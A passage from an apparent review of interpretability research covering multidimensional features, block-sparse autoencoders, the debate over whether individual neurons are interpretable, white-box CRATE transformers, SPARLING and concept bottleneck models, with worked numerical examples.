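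up to a common scale, and these seven points lie on a circle. The two waves have equal eigenvalues because moving every day along by one leaves the table unchanged, so no day can serve as a natural starting point. This derivation applies to vectors computed from word counts. A language model's middle layers might form the circle for another reason, for instance because a fixed rotation would take any day to the day three days later.

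The circle needs both dimensions because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62. But the two coordinates aren't separate concepts. Their squares always add up to 1, so fixing one leaves at most two values for the other. "Striped" and "furry" also span a plane, but the strength of each can change while the other stays the same. A feature is multidimensional when no choice of axes splits it into parts that can vary separately.

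### How single directions break up a circle

An SAE can represent the seven days perfectly with seven directions, one active at a time. But nothing in this code shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

A finite set of directions cannot exactly represent a continuous feature, such as the orientation of a curved line, if only one direction can be active at a time. If an SAE has n directions spaced evenly around a circle, the worst-placed point is 180/n degrees from the nearest one, and the SAE misses a fraction sin²(180°/n) of that point's squared length. This is 15% with eight directions and about 1% with 32. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so larger SAEs can keep reducing it by dividing the circle into smaller pieces. Some of the feature splitting described earlier could come from this, in which case the smaller features would be no more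 basic than the continuous one.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each direction with a block of b directions. In the notation used so far, their model is

f(x) = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + A_G z_G

where each A_g now contains b directions and each z_g is a list of b strengths. Only a few of the G blocks are active for any input, but within an active block all the strengths can be nonzero. Whether a block is active tells us if the concept is present, and the strengths tell us where on its circle or surface the input lies.

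They derive the training problem from two assumptions about each block. It is usually off, and when it is on, every point within a ball is equally likely. The most probable code then minimises

½ ‖f(x) − Σ A_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

so moving around inside an active block costs nothing. The code doesn't depend on the axes chosen within a block, because one can rotate them and rotate the strengths to match. Solving this problem exactly takes too long, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

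- The "vanilla" version computes all the strengths with one layer of weights and keeps the k blocks whose lists of strengths are longest.
- The "Grassmannian" version also keeps the k longest, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular, and the encoder reuses them as its weights.
- The "group lasso" version shortens every block by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, the block (3, −4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, −3.2), while the block (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes zero.

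None of them applies ReLU to individual strengths, because that would confine a block to one wedge of its plane and exclude most of the circle.

To test the designs, Fel and colleagues generated artificial representations by adding up a few known shapes at a time, including lines, circles, spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces. They matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the shape's variation that block reproduced. The three designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a possible 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

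The data came from the same model that motivated the blocks, so this result shows that the designs work when their assumptions hold. The score also counts only the best match for each shape. An SAE that reconstructs a circle accurately with eight features would score badly, so the 0.53 measures how much the SAE splits shapes across features, not how much information it loses.

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error can't determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead compared description length, the amount of information needed to record the codes and the remaining error. Every extra number a method uses adds to this length. On DINOv3, all three designs gave shorter descriptions than SAEs, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Some blocks captured lighting and shadows separately from objects. In a picture of a rabbit, an SAE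 had one feature for the ears and another for the face, while a single block covered the face and placed the nose and the eyes in different regions.

A short description may not be meaningful, and blocks are harder for people to interpret than single directions. A feature with one direction has only one strength to read, but the axes inside a block have no fixed meaning, so a person first has to work out what different positions in the block represent.

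### Fragments with another cause

Features can break up even when there is no hidden curve. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines SAEs for vision models that divide an image into small square patches and give each patch its own representation. The features often had holes. For example, a feature for grass would be active on only some patches of a lawn, and different features would be active on the rest.

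The paper traces part of this to the training loss, which sums an error and a sparsity penalty computed separately for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches therefore doesn't change the loss. But in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its representation better than the same number of random patches from the same image do, so the layout contains information that the SAE does not use.

The remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, represents each patch's code as the sum of a smooth part and a local part. The loss penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches and rewards contrast between their local parts, so that edges and small objects don't blur into their surroundings. On artificial data with a known dictionary, this recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, features matched labelled concepts better and covered more complete regions with all four types of SAE tested.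 The method also increased reconstruction error, mostly in fine detail.

SPATIAL-SAE still gives every concept a single direction, so at least some of the fragmentation in vision models goes away without any curved features. When an SAE splits a concept into pieces, the split is weak evidence for a curve until someone has checked for this simpler cause. As with the block designs, the artificial data had the structure that the method assumes.

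### Could a circle be made of directions?

A defender of single directions can describe the circle as seven directions, one for each day, with only one active at a time and similar directions for neighbouring days. f(x) = A z(x) then still holds, and the circle is a property of the dictionary A instead of a new kind of feature. The toy models in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* support this view, because their inputs were lists of separate concept strengths and training still placed correlated concepts in circles.

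Seven separate directions and a single circular variable describe the seven days equally well, but they could make different predictions when a text leaves the day uncertain. If the model gives Monday and Thursday equal weight and adds both directions at half strength, the result lies close to the centre of the circle, at 22% of the radius. A model with a single circular variable would have to represent the day as a point on the circle, perhaps between Tuesday and Wednesday. Separate directions are a less attractive description of orientation and other continuous features, because an arbitrary number of them is needed for what looks like one property.

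A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, and treats linearity as much more important. Most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but not to features that don't behave linearly. In that sense the block model is a modest revision, because it still adds up its parts.

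*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the idea that concepts are directions. If they were, adding more of one direction should strengthen the same concept, and adding two directions together should give both concepts. Hewitt agrees that rings for the days of the week are a weak counterexample, because a linear probe can still read them. To find stronger ones, Hewitt used gradient descent to search for steering vectors, which are added to a language model's representations to change its behaviour. A single direction produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third one.

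The obvious objection is that gradient descent searched for these vectors, so they may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Hewitt answers that averages of representations, a common source of steering vectors, are just as unnatural, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely. Both points seem fair. The experiments show that later layers can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways, which is a good reason to distrust predictions about untested interventions. But they don't rule out that the representations of ordinary texts are sums of directions, and Hewitt concedes that some directions may be truly linear.

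### Why neurons have preferred axes

If a network passes a representation directly into the next set of weights, rotating both together does not change any output, as in neural collapse. There is then no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single neuron.

Applying a nonlinear function to each number separately makes the choice of axes matter. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (2.8, 1.4). ReLU leaves this unchanged because both numbers are positive, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotated network therefore computes something different.

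In a transformer, these axes occur inside the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers takes the representation, computes a longer list of neuron activations by applying a function to each neuron separately, and converts the result back into d numbers, which it adds to the representation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector. The layer's contribution therefore has the familiar form A z(x), where z(x) lists the neurons' activations and the columns of A are their output vectors. This dictionary is part of the network, so it doesn't have to be learned separately, has no reconstruction error, and is the same for every researcher. But it describes only what one layer adds, and its usefulness depends on whether the activations are sparse and the neurons are interpretable.

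For several years most researchers assumed that the neuron was not the right unit. In 2023 Anthropic called it the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this is only one possible cause of mixed responses. Shi and colleagues give another, which is that the concept directions are rotated relative to the neurons. For example, if "striped" is (0.6, 0.8) and "furry" is (0.8, −0.6), the two directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as concepts, yet the first neuron responds to both.

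### As sparse as an SAE?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and SAE features on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a language model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to produce this difference. They estimated each component's effect on the difference from 300 pairs of sentences and kept the components with the largest effects. They then replaced all other activations with their averages and measured how much of the difference remained on 40 new pairs. They also tested removing only the circuit, which should eliminate the difference.

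Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. The first was that previous studies had treated a feed-forward layer's outputs as its neurons. These outputs have already been converted back to d dimensions, where the axes are no longer privileged. Using the activations before the conversion made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. The second was the method of estimating effects. A better method removed the remaining difference, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the preference almost perfectly, which is close to the number of SAE features needed.

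They also traced how the model answers two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons carried out the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

The circuit can be as small as two hundred neurons partly because it only has to account for the difference between singular and plural. Replacing the other neurons with their averages preserves everything the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

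### Did researchers misread the mixed neurons?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and rejects the standard explanation of mixed neurons. Much of the early evidence for that explanation came from the image classifier InceptionV1. In a famous example from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car feature in this network seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Another well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

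Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. After retraining the network with standard architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Over a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. Under the superposition account, smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

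The often-quoted 90% comes from a different network, the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each sign, or "pole", can have a different function. In preliminary checks, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

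These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single job that later extended to related text. The history explains how the meanings are connected, but a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. A stricter judge would get a lower figure, so the estimate needs a test with fixed rules and independent raters. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

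Representations could be in superposition even if each neuron represented only one concept. A feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but adds their output vectors together in 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons contribute more than 4,096 distinct concepts, those concepts must interfere in the representation that later layers receive. Cammarata's evidence is about the neurons, while SAEs usually decompose the representation after this addition, whose parts would still need to be separated even if each neuron represented one concept.

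### How many neurons does a model need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims more systematically on a single language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so it performed almost as well with the remaining 7.8%.

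They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the passages used for comparison were random text, so a vague description would often be enough. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that success on familiar texts may not extend to nonsense, to patterns that first appear in the prompt, or to attempts to trick the model.

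inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai found the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token rose steeply.

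| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure is also favourable because it excludes the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share to about 18% under the same rule, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. Grouping the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai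 has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

The number of active parts matters more to someone reading an explanation than the fraction that are active. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 active neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, while its representations have only 5,376 dimensions. SAEs usually describe a representation with tens or hundreds of active features, though with some error, so by this measure neurons are a much less sparse code than SAE features.

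This is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues reported. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it does, including what it does for every sentence, so reproducing the whole prediction requires keeping every neuron that supports any part of it. Explaining why a model predicted one word rather than another takes far fewer parts.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

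Part of the dispute about mixed neurons arises because a neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated inputs yet have a consistent output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

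Looking at output vectors in this way, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% can't be compared directly with the 10% of poles that fall outside Cammarata's "one main job". A neuron always adds the same output vector, varying only its size and sign, so a neuron that responds to ten unrelated topics could still count as having a single contribution. The 1% also depends on the J-lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to interpret the vectors, because they would not have counted a second meaning that the tool missed.

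Whether a neuron's inputs or its output matter more depends on the use. Monitoring a model for a concept requires a neuron that is active whenever the concept is present and only then. If other inputs also activate the neuron, it causes false alarms, even if its output vector represents only that concept. Steering a model requires only the output vector. Shone and Dunlap's practical tests fit this pattern. Steering with neurons required no training and worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

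## Can a network be designed to have sparse, low-dimensional representations?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and studies of neurons to look for structure in networks that nobody designed to have it. Some researchers instead design networks to have this structure, which requires a way to measure how well a set of representations is organised and layers that improve that organisation.

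### Measuring structure in bits

The coding rate is roughly the number of bits per representation that it takes to store a set of representations with an error of about ε. If the n columns of Z are representations of d numbers each, the coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) Z Zᵀ)

The determinant is a product of d factors, one for each perpendicular direction. A factor is large if the points spread far along its direction compared with ε, and it is 1 if they don't spread at all, so an unused direction adds no bits. The formula models the points as a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero, and is approximate for other shapes.

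If the points belong to groups, such as classes, the rate reduction is the coding rate of the whole set minus the average coding rate of the groups, weighted by their sizes:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (nₖ/n) R(Zₖ)

The rate reduction is large when the whole set is spread out but each group is compact. For example, two groups of two points can lie in a plane, with ε = 0.1. One group is (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other is also a pair of opposite points at distance 1 from the centre, on a line at an angle θ to the first. Each group has a coding rate of ½ log₂ 201 bits, whatever the angle. The determinant in the coding rate for the whole set is 10,201 − 10,000 cos²θ.

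| Angle between the groups | Whole set | Average group | Rate reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 3.83 bits | 3.83 bits | 0 |
| 45° | 6.17 bits | 3.83 bits | 2.35 bits |
| 90° | 6.66 bits | 3.83 bits | 2.83 bits |

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Rotating a whole group doesn't change its own coding rate, so only R(Z) depends on how the groups are oriented relative to each other. Replacing ZZᵀ with ZᵀZ, the table of dot products between points, leaves the determinant in R(Z) unchanged. By Fischer's inequality, a standard result about determinants, that determinant is largest when every dot product between points in different groups is zero. If there are enough dimensions, the best arrangement therefore puts the groups in orthogonal subspaces.

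Each group should spread out within its subspace. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and only one of them uses a certain direction. If the spread along that direction adds ½ log(1 + x) to the coding rate of the whole set, it adds ¼ log(1 + 2x) to the average coding rate of the groups. The first amount is always larger because (1 + x)² is greater than 1 + 2x, so the spread increases the rate reduction. The lengths of the representations have to be fixed, since otherwise making them longer would keep raising the rate reduction.

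This is the opposite of neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a point. In four dimensions, two groups of two points have a rate reduction of 5.67 bits if all four points are perpendicular, but 3.33 bits if each group shrinks to a single point. If those two single points are opposite each other, as in neural collapse with two classes, the rate reduction is zero, because the formula doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite. A network with a high rate reduction could therefore keep the differences between individual dogs that a collapsed layer discards.

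But the coding rate can't identify the concepts within a subspace. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) notes that the rate depends only on second-order statistics, the same information that principal component analysis uses. Rotating all the representations together leaves the rate unchanged. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract a penalty on the total size of the entries, which favours representations with many zeros. They call the result the sparse rate reduction.

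### One layer of CRATE

Yu and colleagues designed CRATE, a transformer in which each layer is meant to increase the sparse rate reduction. An earlier network, ReduNet, took gradient steps directly on the rate reduction, but its designers could verify it only on small datasets.

CRATE's tokens, such as image patches, have no group labels, so each layer learns K subspaces instead. The compression term sums the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto these subspaces, rather than averaging over groups.

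The layer's attention step is meant to lower the compression term. An exact gradient step would require inverting a large matrix for each subspace, so Yu and colleagues approximate (I + M)⁻¹ by I − M. This leaves a formula in which each token changes according to its dot products with the others. They then convert the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. For each subspace, the layer now does the following:

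1. It projects all the tokens onto the subspace.
2. It computes the dot product of each token with every other token, and turns these into weights.
3. It adds to each token the weighted average of the projected tokens.

An attention head in an ordinary transformer does almost the same, but it uses separate matrices to compare the tokens and to average them, while CRATE uses one matrix for both.

The thresholding step is meant to make the tokens sparse while keeping the whole set spread out. Yu and colleagues assume that the layer's dictionary D has nearly perpendicular directions, so rewriting the tokens in terms of D hardly changes their coding rate. Only sparsity is then left to improve. The layer takes one step of iterative thresholding, starting from the compressed tokens Y:

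Z = ReLU(Y + η Dᵀ(Y − D Y) − ηλ)

This replaces the feed-forward layer of an ordinary transformer. In this version of CRATE, the dictionary D is square, so the code has only as many entries as there are dimensions, with no extra entries to represent more concepts.

The sparse rate reduction determines only the form of the layers. The subspaces and dictionaries come from training on an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy for classification, so training can produce values that make the sparse rate reduction worse. Yu and colleagues also replaced part of the attention formula with an unrestricted matrix because this made training much faster, but the replacement further weakens the link to the theory.

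### Accuracy and interpretability

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with standard vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned the networks on smaller datasets.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
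| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 83.2% | 88.6% |

CRATE-Base performs close to the standard transformer of the same size. But on ImageNet the smallest ViT slightly beat the largest CRATE, which has 14 times as many parameters. Yu and colleagues used simple designs with little tuning. After pre-training on a larger dataset, CRATE-Base reached 79.5% accuracy. A later version, CRATE-α, has a wider dictionary and takes more than one thresholding step.

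In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) built a language model of this kind about the size of GPT-2. Each layer's dictionary has four times as many directions as the representation has dimensions. The thresholding block computes a code in two steps and multiplies it by the dictionary to produce the next representation, so f(x) = A z(x) holds exactly at that point, without the reconstruction error of an SAE.

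Bai and Ma scored the neurons with the automatic description test that researchers often use for SAE features. The scores were up to 103% higher than for the GPT-2 architecture, though their model was worse at predicting the next token. They attribute the higher scores to neurons that respond more consistently to relevant tokens. The experiments with random networks showed that neurons that detect a single word also do well on this test, so some of the gain could come from simpler features.

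### Do the layers improve the objective?

In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found that CRATE's attention step raises the compression term it is meant to lower. A direction along which the tokens have a scaled squared spread of x contributes ½ ln(1 + x) to this term, which is about x/2 − x²/4 for small x. The attention formula drops the part that comes from x/2, leaving −x²/4. This decreases as x grows, so a step that lowers it spreads the tokens out. When Hu and colleagues applied 12 such steps to random tokens, every step raised the compression term.

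Complete layers did better. In untrained 12-layer networks, the sparse rate reduction, which should rise, rose almost steadily through the first nine layers and then fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU in the thresholding step may do some of the compressing. As training went on, however, the sparse rate reduction fell at nearly every layer. They suspect that the untrained layers compress too much and that training restores information the task needs.

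*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that presents CRATE, reports that each layer consistently lowers both the compression term and the number of nonzero entries. Both results could be right, because Hu and colleagues' measure also includes the coding rate of the whole set. If that rate falls faster than the compression term, the overall objective can get worse even as the layers compress and sparsify the tokens.

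Hu and colleagues also reversed the sign of the attention step so that it would compress. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.9% with the formula as derived to 81.5%. The usual CRATE, with its unrestricted matrix, reached 86.7%, so following the theory more closely helped less than relaxing it.

The objective may still indicate how well a network generalises. Among trained CRATE variants of the same width, networks with a better sparse rate reduction tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, the highest of more than 20 measures. But adding the objective to the training loss raised the usual CRATE's accuracy only from 86.67% to 86.79%, so there is little evidence that improving the objective causes better generalisation.

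Researchers are still deriving new architectures from the coding rate. *PRISM* (2026) separates signal from noise by assigning them to orthogonal subspaces. It treats the coding rate as a measure of volume because the formula was derived for a bell-shaped distribution, which real representations may not follow.

### Recovering concepts without labels

CRATE makes every layer sparse, but its design doesn't ensure that the nonzero entries match real concepts. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023; accepted at ICLR 2026) makes a single middle layer extremely sparse and tests whether it recovers concepts known in advance.

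In the main example, the input is a noisy image of 100 × 100 pixels with three to six different digits arranged roughly in a circle. The desired output lists the digits counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. A detector network g processes small windows of the image and marks which of ten concepts is present at each position. A second network h receives only these marks and produces the list. Training uses images and lists, but never the positions of the digits or examples of single digits. On average, only 4.5 of the 100,000 possible marks (0.0045%) should be active.

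Gupta and colleagues prove that a low error in the output guarantees a low error in the concepts, apart from their order, if the detector marks exactly as many concepts as there really are and three assumptions hold:

- Concepts are far enough apart that their surrounding windows don't overlap.
- The appearance of each concept is independent of where it is and what surrounds it, and the background has the same statistics everywhere.
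- Every kind of concept matters. In at least a share α of cases, removing a concept or changing it into another kind gives a different but plausible input with a different correct output.

Suppose the detector often misses a 3, or uses the same mark for 3 and 8. The second assumption implies that it makes this mistake equally often wherever the digit appears. The third implies that some pairs of images differ only in that digit but have different correct outputs. When the detector gives both images in such a pair the same marks, h must get at least one of them wrong.

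The proof bounds the concept error by a constant times the output error. For the digit images the constant is at least 70,000, even with α at its maximum of 1, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if fewer than about one output in 70,000 is wrong. The experiments didn't come close to that accuracy, but the concepts were still mostly right.

SPARLING makes the layer sparse by subtracting a threshold from each value and setting negative results to zero. It computes the threshold for each concept from recent data so that a fixed share of positions stays active. Training starts with a dense layer and cuts this share by a quarter each time accuracy passes a target. Training that started at the final sparsity failed, with output errors of about 70%. The table compares SPARLING with an ordinary sparsity penalty on the digit images.

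| Method | Active marks | Output error | Marks with no digit | Digits confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 37% | 0.7% | 99.99% | 50% |
| Penalty of 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 99.9% | 48% |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.021% | 70% | 91% | 46% |
| SPARLING | 0.005% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the network produced accurate lists even though its marks were useless as digit detectors. The marks also have to be extremely sparse, because having two or three times too many active often led to much more confusion between digits.

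Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of mathematical formulas and with recordings of spoken digits. Average concept errors stayed below 10%, except that the detector often missed fraction bars, brackets and plus signs in the formulas. It missed them because h could compute the output without them, which violates the third assumption. To check that h used the marks properly, they changed one kind of mark into another. The output changed as expected in 99% of cases for the digit images, 86% for the formulas and 93% for the recordings.

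### Sparsity during training or afterwards

An SAE leaves the network unchanged, so information missing from its code can still affect the decision. In SPARLING, h receives only the sparse marks. SPARLING also uses evidence from the task to learn its concepts, which an SAE doesn't do. A detector that confuses 3 and 8 produces wrong lists, whereas an SAE that merges two rare concepts may lose only a little reconstruction accuracy. The disadvantage is that nothing in training makes SPARLING learn concepts the task doesn't require, such as the fraction bars.

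Sparsity also reduces accuracy. SPARLING's output errors were generally higher than those of the same network without the sparse layer. Most of the difference disappeared when Gupta and colleagues removed the threshold, froze the detector and retrained h. They conclude that the detector had found enough information for the task. But without the threshold, h can also use weak signals that the threshold had removed, so a person can no longer check the decision from the sparse marks alone.

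Building sparsity in also requires training a new network and fixing assumptions about its concepts in advance. If an SAE's assumptions are wrong, researchers can train another SAE on the same network, but with SPARLING they would have to retrain the network itself. Gupta and colleagues tried SPARLING on RNA splicing, where the concepts are the sites where proteins attach to RNA. These sites can overlap, which violates the first assumption. SPARLING distinguished the kinds of site better than chance, but it missed more sites than a random baseline did.

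## Why do interpretable classifiers need few concepts per decision?

Retraining a whole network to make it sparse takes a lot of computation, so many interpretable classifiers keep an existing network and replace only its final decision stage. Most follow the design of the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their models first predicted concepts that people had labelled in the training images, such as whether a bird had a curved beak, and then predicted the species from those concepts alone. A user who spots a wrong concept can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

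Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so later versions take the scores from CLIP. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model writes short descriptions of each class, and CLIP scores how well an image matches each description by the cosine similarity between their vectors. One of the descriptions with the largest weights for "badger" is "black-and-white striped fur". The label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM) extends this to other networks by training a linear layer to imitate CLIP's scores.

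The final layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. During training, a penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. Here is one decision with three concepts, where a score of 0 means average for the training images:

| Concept | Score | Weight for "badger" | Contribution | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
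| Striped fur | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Short legs | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Long neck | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.5 | | 2 |

The model chooses "badger", mostly because of the short legs. If a user sees that tall grass is hiding the legs and changes that score to −1.5, the totals become −0.5 and 5, and the answer changes to "zebra". In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which their model mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that one concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

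### Random words can do the same job

Suppose a network has 512 dimensions and we choose 600 concepts, whose vectors are the columns of A. The concept scores are then s(x) = Aᵀf(x). An ordinary linear classifier gives each class the score w·f(x), where w is a list of 512 weights. If the 600 vectors span the whole space, some list v of 600 numbers satisfies A v = w, and therefore

w·f(x) = (A v)·f(x) = v·(Aᵀf(x)) = v·s(x)

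The weighted sum of concept scores equals the ordinary classifier's score for every input. This equality doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. With suitable weights, 600 random vectors would also reproduce the classifier's score, because they span all 512 dimensions with probability one.

A dense final layer can be just as accurate with meaningless concepts as with meaningful ones, so we can't judge the concepts by its accuracy. For example, in two dimensions, let the nonsense words "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud" have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let "striped" be (1, 0). Since (1, 0) is (2, 1) minus (1, 1), a classifier can measure stripes by subtracting the "mdacdbud" score from the "yeoxs" score. For the representation (3, 1), those scores are 7 and 4, and their difference is 3, the same as the "striped" score.

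Using fewer concepts than dimensions only gradually limits how well random concepts can reproduce a classifier. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves that with m random concepts in d dimensions, the expected squared error in reproducing any linear classifier is at most proportional to 1 − m/d, because m random directions capture, on average, a share m/d of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector w. With 256 concepts in 512 dimensions, half of that squared length is missing on average. But large errors in reproducing a classifier often have little effect on its accuracy. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov used a random matrix to reduce a vision transformer's representations from 768 numbers to 64, which amounts to using 64 random concepts, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

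*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot et al., 2026) tested the argument on 100 ImageNet classes. Linear CBMs scored above 85% even when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The proposed remedy is to add a ReLU inside the layers that compute the concept scores, which keeps the two linear steps from merging into one. With this change, accuracy was 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower with irrelevant ones. That is roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Accuracy now depends partly on the concepts, but a high score still doesn't prove that they are meaningful.

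Tapli and colleagues also propose checking the concepts before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts dominate and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 are equal. On the ImageNet classes, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On bird photographs, however, it was 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, so CLIP-like models may not distinguish fine details of birds well enough for this check to be useful.

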